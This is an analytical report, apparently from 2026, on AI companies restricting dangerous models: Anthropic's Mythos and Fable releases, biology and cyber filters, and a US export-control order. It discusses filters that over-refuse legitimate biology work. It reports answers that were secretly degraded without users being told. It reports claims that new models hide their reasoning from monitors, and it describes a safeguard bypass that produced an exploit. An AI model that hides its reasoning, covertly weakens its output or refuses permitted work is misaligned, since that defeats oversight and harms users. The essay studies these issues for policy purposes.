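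Nobody has measured how much crime the restriction prevented. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported a restrained reaction among security specialists in May. A quiet first month could mean either that the danger had been exaggerated or that the restriction had worked. The public release of GPT-5.5 is a slightly better test. It caused no catastrophe, although the model was less skilled than the version of Mythos Preview that the partners used.

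### Why slow repair limits the head start

Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic sent maintainers about 3,500 new reports, and the maintainers fixed about 530 flaws, or 23 a week. The number of reported flaws without a known repair grew from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent nothing more. The count is too high, because Anthropic misses some repairs and sent more than 3,000 of the reports without an outside check, so some will turn out to be mistaken or trivial. But the backlog is clearly growing, and a better model would lengthen it while leaving the number of repairs about the same.

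On these figures, each extra month of restriction allows about 100 more repairs to open-source software. A repair protects users only once they install it, which some take months to do. Criminals can also learn from a published repair that older copies have a flaw, so people who find flaws usually wait about 45 days after the repair before giving details.

Other people can find the flaws in the queue before Anthropic reports them. Garrity identified 18 that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic's report. If friendly researchers discovered these flaws independently, hostile ones could too. As of November, Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 of the 6,009 findings that outside firms had confirmed. Some of the rest were duplicates of known bugs, but according to the dashboard, a shortage of people held up many of the others.

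Companies that repair their own code do far better. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws while it was still testing the model. Business customers of Claude Security, which uses a weaker public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, who must understand a stranger's report and then write and test a repair in their spare time. A head start therefore helps large companies with engineers to spare more than it helps the free software that those companies and everyone else rely on.

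Anthropic's spending did not match this problem, because it offered up to 25 times as much in free use of the model as it gave to open-source groups in cash. Partners can use the model to write repairs as well as to find flaws, but a volunteer still has to check each repair. In June the company said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them, which seems right. Paying maintainers would probably have protected more people than spending the same amount on extra searching by partners.

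### How long the head start lasts

Some critics think that withholding a model is pointless because free ones will soon match it. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model this capable on a computer at home. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so no company can watch their users or cut them off. Uren cites an independent evaluation that found Kimi 2.5, a free Chinese model, competitive on structured security tasks with the best American models of a month or two earlier, but still weaker at finding and exploiting flaws.

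Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. Counting from April, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027. Those dates may be too early for this particular skill, because Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend for leading models. Open models that trail the trend by six to nine months would therefore need 13 to 16 months to match it, until May to August 2027.

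Uren is right that a restriction like this can't last, but Anthropic never needed it to. Even a six-month head start is worth having if people use it well. But repairs are slow. If the head start lasted until August 2027, maintainers would have fixed about 1,500 flaws by then, equal to a quarter of those that outside firms had confirmed by November. Attackers with an equally good free model could look for the rest. Both sides of this argument lead to much the same advice, to spend the head start on repairs.

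### Who chooses, and who waits

The week after the launch, Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* objected that a private company was deciding by itself which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. If it overlooked the software in a hospital or a power grid, people who had no say in the choice would suffer the consequences. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to favour some organisations, since Amazon and Google, both launch partners, are large investors in it. The scheme also brought Anthropic excellent publicity.

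Anthropic could reply that somebody had to choose the defenders quickly and no public body was ready to. The company talked to the US government before and after the launch, and it has suggested that an independent organisation might eventually run such projects. The reply is reasonable for the first weeks but weakens over time, because a company with months to plan can publish its criteria and let outsiders apply.

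A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI described a different method in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams by verifying their identity and looking for evidence that they do legitimate security work. The company rejects the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its method is fairer to a small security firm than an invitation list, but OpenAI still writes the criteria, and it gave its least restricted model first to a limited group it had vetted. Checking identity also works better against strangers than against a dishonest employee of an approved company.

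A small organisation that does not write software, such as a dentist's office or a village council, gains more from Microsoft's repairs than it would from its own access to the model. Makers of specialised software lose more from being left out. Schneier on Security points out that language models do best on the kind of popular software that was common in their training, and are least reliable with medical devices, factory controls and regional banks' systems. An expert in one of those fields, including a hostile one, could get much more out of the model than Anthropic's own engineers. In June Anthropic partly addressed this by adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, but it estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need such tools.

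Secrecy made all of this harder to judge. In April outsiders could not tell how often the model raised false alarms, and by June Schneier was complaining that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because details of an unrepaired flaw would help criminals. Since the launch in April, Anthropic has published hashes for findings that it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code calculated from the full description of a finding. It does not reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the description has not changed.

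Anthropic has also answered the question about false alarms for the findings it has had checked. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 by November and found 94.2 per cent of them valid. The reviewed findings are only a sixth of the total, however, and the firms look first at those that seem most serious, so the rate for the rest could be lower. The 94.2 per cent also includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs maintainers don't intend to fix. The ledger's totals would be easy to audit and reveal nothing dangerous, so there is little excuse for the inconsistencies Garrity found.

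### Concentrated power

A broader objection is that restricted access gives too much power to those who have it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued this in a 2023 essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. If only a few companies and governments can use the most powerful models, he wrote, they gain an advantage that the rest of society cannot check. He thought society would be safer if many people could use the models to defend it, and he wanted governments to regulate harmful uses instead of the models. Howard took the risks seriously, and had warned in 2019 that text generators like GPT-2 could drown out other writing online.

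The Stimson Center, an American foreign policy institute, applied the argument to Mythos. It fears that restrictions will leave control of AI with a few companies and US agencies, and divert money and attention from stronger defences. It cites the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget while tightening control of models. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, but worries that less scrupulous companies will copy the precedent.

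Howard's view depends on defence growing stronger as more people get the tools. In software security that is only partly true, because more searchers will find more flaws while the same few volunteers repair them. Until repair speeds up, a sudden general release would probably help attackers more than defenders. This supports a temporary restriction, but Glasswing began without an end date. The number of organisations with access had grown from about 50 to about 200 by June, and only Anthropic can make it grow faster. Setting an expiry date, and requiring Anthropic to give public reasons for any extension, would meet much of the objection with little loss of safety.

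### From exception to common practice

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all now give vetted defenders abilities that they withhold from the public, though they restrict different things. In April, alongside its wider programme, OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of a public model trained to refuse fewer security requests. By May OpenAI had three levels of access, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The public got GPT-5.5 with the usual safeguards, verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, and a small group got GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as authorised testing of a client's defences. OpenAI said GPT-5.5-Cyber was more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not meant to be much more capable. OpenAI's approach withholds far less from ordinary users than Anthropic's did, but relies on the safeguards in the public version.

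On 16 April OpenAI extended the practice to biology with GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and related research offered only through trusted access. Eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to apply since 11 September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

Google followed Anthropic on 30 September by withholding its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Argon went first to members of Google's Fairwind Program, which gives early access to defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telephone companies. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the aim as a "critical head start", which was also Anthropic's reasoning. Google also wanted time to strengthen its safeguards, according to Mint's *Gemini 4 Argon*.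 About two weeks later, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers, and said it would give hundreds more vetted defenders a version without the security safeguards (CNA, *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*).

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with filters that pass risky questions to an older model. The release came sooner than Anthropic's statements had suggested. On 2 June it had written that, as far as it knew, no developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A US order took Fable 5 offline three days after its release. A successor, Fable 5.2, is now on general sale. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access through which security professionals can apply for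 versions with fewer filters, and the Glasswing partners have moved into one of them.

All three companies now have a similar arrangement, in which anyone can use the main model but only vetted users can use it without some of its safeguards. The original restriction delayed public access by a few weeks or months. That is short compared with the 20 years in RAND's stricter scenario for self-driving cars, although nobody has estimated what the public lost from the delay.

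The next restrictions may last longer. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who know of the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some want to keep future models for internal use only, and others want to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous and Mills could not show readers the models, but the companies did not dismiss the concern. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

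These employees are worried about a risk that trusted access was never meant to address. Glasswing is meant to keep bad people from misusing an obedient model. Mills's sources say that the newest models are hard to control even in the companies' own tests, and that some hide their reasoning from the people who monitor them. Vetting customers does nothing about that, and neither does keeping the model inside the company. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

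Under one proposal, companies would keep such models in-house and sell only the models' output, such as scientific results or finished software. The public would get some of the benefits, and outsiders could not misuse the models directly. But only the companies' staff could use the most powerful AI in the world, which is the concentration of power that Howard warned about.

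## Claude Fable 5's biology filters: blocking by topic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and gave its Project Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5. The two are the same model and differ only in their safety classifiers, some of which Anthropic switches off in Mythos 5 for customers it has vetted.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), lists three areas the filters cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train another model). Anthropic also limited help with building advanced AI models, which caused a separate dispute. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal unless they turn on this fallback.

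### Why the biology filter was so broad

In May 2025, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only "a narrow class" of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to its *Activating ASL3 protections*. In Fable 5, they blocked most requests about biology and chemistry.

The company gave two reasons. It was worried that well-funded groups would use Claude for dangerous research, and its models could now do real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus that carries gene therapies into cells. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model, that without safeguards the model could significantly help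 well-resourced attackers. Anthropic thought the model still fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but was much less sure of this than for earlier models.

Biology is hard to filter because good and bad projects can begin with the same question. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the virus they want to protect people against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic parts of snake venom. A classifier can judge only the request, and a person with bad intentions can describe a dangerous task as ordinary research.

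Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) sorts requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual use, very likely harmless and clearly harmless. The launch filter was meant to block the first two groups and, as a deliberate safety margin, also blocked a wide range of very likely harmless requests. Anthropic said building a more precise filter first would have delayed the whole model's release by "weeks or months".

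This argument is good for the first few weeks. If Anthropic had delayed Fable 5, biologists would have gone on using Opus 4.8, the same model the filter gave them. The filter left them no worse off than a delay would have, and everyone else got the better model sooner. The argument weakens over time, because a filter can last longer than the delay it replaced.

### When a filter pays for itself

Suppose, hypothetically, that people send a model 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 95 of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 4 per cent of the other 999,900, which is 39,996 requests. It therefore blocks about 421 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. If each wrong block costs the user $1 in time or a worse answer, the filter is worth using only if stopping a harmful request is worth more than about $421.

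The result changes a good deal with the assumptions, which are all invented too:

| Assumption | Cost of wrong blocks | What stopping a harmful request must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $39,996 | $421 |
| A good fallback answer cuts the cost of a wrong block to 5 cents | $2,000 | $21 |
| The same, but 1 per cent of wrong blocks cost a researcher $200 each | $81,980 | $863 |
| As in the first row, but only one request in the million is harmful | $40,000 | $42,105 |

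The fallback greatly reduces what users lose to the filter when the weaker model answers nearly as well as the stronger one. It also gives a hostile user the weaker model's answer, so a block prevents only the extra harm that the stronger model would have made possible. In the third row, 400 researchers together lose 40 times as much as the other 39,600 users combined, so an average can mislead.

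The possibility of catastrophe can outweigh all of this. If a harmful request could lead to a disaster costing $10 billion, the filter in the first row is worthwhile as long as blocking that request lowers the chance of the disaster by more than about one in 24 million. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so the argument is hard to refute and easy to overuse. The same argument applies to the benefits lost through wrong blocks. If a wrong block could prevent the development of a medicine worth $10 billion, and were 1/421 as likely to do so as a harmful request is to cause the disaster, the two would cancel out. So a tiny chance of catastrophe justifies blocking questions about blood tests much more easily than blocking drug research.

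### What the filters cost users

Anthropic reported on the day of the release that the filters triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions. The figure was therefore based on early data. It covers all topics and counts correct blocks as well as mistakes.

Outside testers found much higher rates, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. Artificial Analysis, which tried the model before launch, found that it fell back for about 8 per cent of the tasks in the company's index, mostly science questions. Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks that a model has to carry out by itself. Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

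These figures don't contradict each other, because test-makers ask far more science questions than ordinary users do. The filter might interrupt a biologist all day without ever affecting a lawyer. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent, but its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93 to 56 per cent, moving it from second place to 94th.

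How much users lose in a fallback also depends on how good the weaker model is. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it did by itself, and the pass rate was 17.6 per cent on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The diverted tasks may have been harder, which would explain part of the gap. For research, the best evidence comes from Anthropic itself. Its scientists compared molecular biology ideas without knowing which model had written them, and preferred Mythos 5's ideas to those of Opus models about 80 per cent of the time.

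The filter also blocked ordinary health questions, including requests to explain symptoms or laboratory results. Opus 4.8 could answer most of these well, so each block probably did little harm, but there must have been a great many of them.

Researchers had more to lose from the filters. In July Anthropic invited applications for grants to study rare diseases. Clinical Research News' *Anthropic Announces Rare Disease Research Claude Grants* (2026) reported that winners could spend their credits on Claude Opus or other public models approved for biology. The grants paid for research into treatments but did not let researchers use Anthropic's best model for it.

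Every user also gave up some privacy. Anthropic began keeping all requests to its Mythos-class models for 30 days to investigate misuse and find false positives. It promised not to train models on these requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation because doing so would have given Anthropic its secret questions. In September Anthropic let eligible business customers opt out while it built a system that stores the data on the customer's side.

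### The hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic told users when a weaker model had answered their biology or cybersecurity requests, but at first it gave no such notice when it limited help with AI development. If someone asked for help with the most advanced AI work, such as building the infrastructure that trains large models, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic had deliberately made it less effective. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of its 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. It feared that Claude would speed up rival developers that had weaker safeguards, and its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models.

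The backlash began within hours, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the practice greatly strengthened the argument that safety was an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging other people's. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, worried about scientists who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had written that the limits were narrow and should not affect most AI research.

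The day after the launch, Anthropic told Goldman that it would make the limits visible, and a spokesperson apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests now go to an Opus model, as they do for biology. The spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the filters.

The critics were right to object to the secrecy, even though the limits affected so few requests. A user who sees a block loses one answer, but a user who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may also spend days building on it, and a researcher may conclude that an idea has failed when only the help was poor. Because users can't tell which answers are weakened, a policy that affects three requests in 10,000 gives them a reason to doubt the others. The main argument for secrecy is that a rival who sees a refusal will take the question to another company's model. Someone planning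 a biological weapon would do the same, yet Anthropic chose to make its biology blocks visible.

Anthropic deserves some credit for the disclosure, because critics learned of the practice from its own system card. The embarrassing disclosure brought it a day or two of criticism, whereas Cruise lost its permits after leaving the most important fact out of its accident report. Still, another developer could conclude that it is safer to write shorter system cards. Nobody has measured whether the episode drove users away, and doing so now would be hard because a US order took Fable 5 offline two days after the apology.

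### The August revision

On 7 August Anthropic introduced a more precise biology filter. It had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results and symptoms, teach biology and give doctors and nurses more help with clinical work.

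Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic has described the 85 per cent fall in two ways. In August, it said the figure covered all biology-related fallbacks across its products. In September, its announcement of the next version, *Made with Fable 5.1*, gave the figure as the fall in blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. If the narrower September wording is accurate, researchers may have seen almost no change, and an outsider cannot tell how often the filter still blocks a harmless research question.

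The revision came a little over eight weeks after the launch, so for people with health questions the broad filter lasted about as long as the delay it avoided. Anthropic's argument holds up well for them. For drug researchers, the restriction had by then lasted longer than the reason for it. Anthropic blocks their work because it is dual use, not because the classifier has misread it, so a precise filter would not help them much.

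### Vetting the biologists

Anthropic offers these researchers the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology filters but all other safeguards in place. In June the company had planned to remove the biology and chemistry filters completely for a small number of researchers, and said that some could join within weeks. By September it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to some American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit others, including foreign partners.

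The tradeoff is the same as in cybersecurity, but vetting may suit biology better because most people doing serious work on viruses or toxins belong to an institution with a biosafety committee and a laboratory that inspectors can visit. However, a respectable institution can still run a dangerous project. Anthropic has reported grant applications for risky virus research from state-linked laboratories, so it has to assess the research as well as who is doing it.

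Nationality is a cruder test, because a vaccine laboratory in Brazil or India has as good a claim to the model as one in Boston and may be closer to the disease. OpenAI accepts foreign applicants for GPT-Rosalind. Its older scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, offers less restricted services to selected institutions after checking their biosafety and security. OpenAI acknowledges on the program's page that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers.

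Anthropic's own results suggest how much the excluded biologists are missing. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to 12 targets in the body, an early step in making many drugs, and two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory. Nearly half of them worked, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 per cent. Someone using the public model would get Opus 5's help with the same task, so they would lose only Mythos's advantage over Opus, which may be much smaller than Mythos's advantage over ordinary practice.

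There is little evidence yet of what the programme has achieved. In November TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs* described several companies' work with Claude. One shortened a component of a cancer therapy by about 70 per cent, and another cut the time spent checking manufacturing documents by 89 per cent. These are the companies' own results, mostly from early experiments, and nothing links them to the programme's looser filters. An ordinary model might also be able to check the documents. Better measures would be how many biologists have applied, how long they waited and how many Anthropic rejected. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the newest version is open to vetted organisations through the same route.

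### Did commercial pressure weaken protection?

Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to loosen the filters, because blocked users are unhappy customers. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had just joined the company, called the launch settings "a little too trigger-happy". Anthropic had also filed confidential papers for a stock market listing about a week before the release. It wants to develop drugs too. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps up AI*, a Reuters report from September, describes its new laboratory and its purchase of a biotechnology start-up for about $400 million in shares. Anthropic therefore helps decide which other drug developers may use a tool that its own scientists already have, so it has a reason to be too strict with competitors as well as too lax with paying customers. It also has a reason to be strict with everyone,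 since a disaster traced to Claude would be ruinous for a company about to sell its shares.

Anthropic does not appear to have simply given in to customers. The August revision unblocked questions about symptoms and school biology, where the risk is lowest, but kept drug development blocked, although pharmaceutical companies would pay well for it. In September Anthropic went further in cybersecurity, where it relaxed its rules as well as reducing the filters' mistakes. Fable 5.1 may now look for software flaws, which used to be blocked, but may not write the code to exploit them. This helped cut the filters' interventions by about 60 per cent per session in Anthropic's coding tool. Relaxing the rules was reasonable if Epoch AI was right that Mythos-class models were furthest ahead at exploiting flaws.

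There is some evidence that the filters prevent harm. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports on five cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a researcher planning dangerous work on bird flu could use only Claude's weaker models, which Anthropic estimated gave limited help. In another, an intermediary service sent refused requests on to other AI models with looser safeguards. Because of such displacement, how much harm Anthropic's filters prevent depends partly on its competitors' filters. This is the company's own account, and Business Standard noted that it met some scepticism. Five cases in nine months suggest that serious misuse is rare, as in the last row of the table, although the company can count only the cases it finds.

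None of this shows whether the August revision let more harmful requests through. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish a catch rate with the revision. In the invented example, cutting wrong blocks by 85 per cent saves users about $34,000. If the filter still catches 95 harmful requests, that saving comes with no added harm. If it catches only 90, the revision is worth making only if the five extra misses do less than about $6,800 of harm each. The decision would be easy for most topics but hard for virology.

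A proper check would run the old and new filters on the same large set of harmful requests and publish both catch rates for each topic. With 50 requests, a fall from 95 to 90 per cent would mean only two or three more missed, which could be chance. With 1,000, it would mean 50 more, which is much less likely to be chance. Outsiders should write the requests, because the company has an interest in a good result, and the requests should resemble real laboratory work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* makes a similar point about tests of the models themselves, finding that a virology test of practical laboratory know-how is much more informative than one made of textbook-style questions.

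Anthropic has published something close to this for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten multi-stage hacking challenges. With the public filters, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With basic vetted access, they blocked 46 and the other four succeeded. With fuller access, they blocked none and the model completed 34. The test is small and Anthropic ran it, but the results show how much protection each level gives up. Publishing catch rates for biology before and after each revision would help attackers very little and would largely settle whether the filters became more precise or merely weaker.

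## The US order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 was released, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone until 1 July. The government used export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending sensitive goods or technology abroad. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of such controls against a particular AI model.

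### From voluntary review to recall

Ten days earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that took a voluntary approach. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide, using classified tests, which models are skilled enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the scheme.

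Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the scheme existed. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and hosts its models. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

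Officials spent much of the next day on the phone with Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. At 5:21 that afternoon, the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. By about 10 pm, users had lost access to Fable 5.

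On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter cybersecurity filter, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations.

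### The government's reasons

Officials had good reason to take the report seriously. Anthropic had been warning Washington since April about the hacking skill of Mythos-class models, and anyone who fully bypassed Fable 5's filters would have had something close to Mythos 5. A partial bypass could have been the first sign of a complete one, and nobody could be sure on a Friday afternoon how much further it would go. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 back on at any time, but officials could not have undone an attack on a hospital or a bank. The recall was also least disruptive in the first few days, before companies had built the model into their systems.

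Officials had other worries besides the report. POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) says that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that the White House felt it had "proof". Officials had also learned a few weeks earlier that a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn that access without any threat. There is weaker support for the claim that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the outlet reporting this claim could not say what evidence the government had.

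The two sides disagree about what happened on the phone. A senior official told POLITICO that the government had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate and that the order was a last resort. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Amodei had refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model. People close to Anthropic said the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without giving details of the threat. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the alleged bypass amounted to nothing, but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down when asked. That seems right, because a voluntary pause of a few days would have done little harm and given Anthropic time to show officials its evidence.

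The order was a poor fit for the problem. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or similar countries would get the models, as Reuters reported in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation he relied on covers military intelligence in a short list of countries, yet he barred citizens of every foreign country and did not say what military use he feared. A bypass works equally well for criminals in Ohio and Moscow, and the order stopped both only because Anthropic could not tell them apart.

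It is also unclear whether using a chatbot counts as an export. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The essay suggests that Commerce's best reply is that rivals could use the answers to train their own models, which is called distillation. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

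### What other models could already do

Anthropic said on the first evening that other public models could find the same flaws, and later published its tests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Some weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

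Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. Two outsiders who had seen some of the evidence support its account. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was far out of line with it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. Both campaigned against the order, so they are not neutral, but nobody has published a test that contradicts them.

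Marginal risk decides whether a recall is useful, because a recall can prevent only the harm that the recalled model adds. If a criminal could get the same flaws and the same exploit from GPT-5.5, taking Fable 5 offline only led the criminal to use GPT-5.5 instead. Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model, so no government could recall it. The remaining risk was that the bypass might lead to abilities that no other public model had. Anthropic found no sign of this, but testing what the researchers obtained cannot show what a more determined attacker might have obtained by the same route.

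As an invented example, suppose a bypass that unlocked all of Mythos 5's abilities would cause $30 million of harm a day, and switching Fable 5 off costs its users $2 million a day. The shutdown is then justified if the chance that the bypass is that serious exceeds about 7 per cent. If officials put the chance at 20 per cent on the first evening, the order prevents $6 million of expected harm a day. If tests then lower the chance to 1 per cent, the order prevents $300,000 of expected harm a day and still costs users $2 million.

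The government had a reasonable case for keeping Fable 5 offline over the first weekend, but its case for doing so into the third week depends on evidence it has never shown. Testing Anthropic's claim would have taken days and required only Amazon's report and a few models that anyone could use.

### What the government kept secret

Commerce sent its letter privately, and the public first saw it when Bloomberg published a copy on 16 June. Neither Amazon's report nor the NSA's assessment of it is public. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether other public models had the same capability and what would persuade him to restore access. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, gives the full list.

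At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed it as they would an ordinary licence application, because a private letter of this kind does not require that review. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, which tests AI models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that both are extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers do not share the alarm that led to the order.

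Some of the secrecy was justified, since publishing a working bypass would help attackers. But the government could have said, without revealing the bypass, whether it had tried the same requests on other models.

### Did defenders lose more than attackers?

On 14 June Stamos published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. SC Media counted 126 signatories, including at least 26 current or former heads of corporate security, and the total later neared 150. They described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and argued that the bypass allowed only the kind of code review that defenders do every day. They also argued that defenders would obey the order and lose a tool, while attackers could use any other model, including Chinese ones only months behind.

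Zack Korman, a co-founder of the security start-up Embroidery, complained that the letter's statements contradicted each other. The tension is real, because if other models were just as good for this work, defenders could switch to them as easily as attackers could, and neither side lost much. The letter makes more sense as a complaint about losing the other things Fable 5 did well, such as long programming tasks. Stamos told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that Fable 5 had looked very promising for automating the systems that detect and respond to attacks.

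The Project Glasswing partners had a stronger complaint, because they lost Mythos 5 itself for two weeks, and foreign partners lost it for longer. Two weeks of weaker searching probably made little difference to open-source software, because maintainers already had a long backlog of reported flaws. A company with engineers ready to fix its own code would have lost more. Attackers lost Fable 5's help too, but its filters had blocked most of what they would have wanted. The letter was probably right that defenders lost more, though neither side lost much in 19 days.

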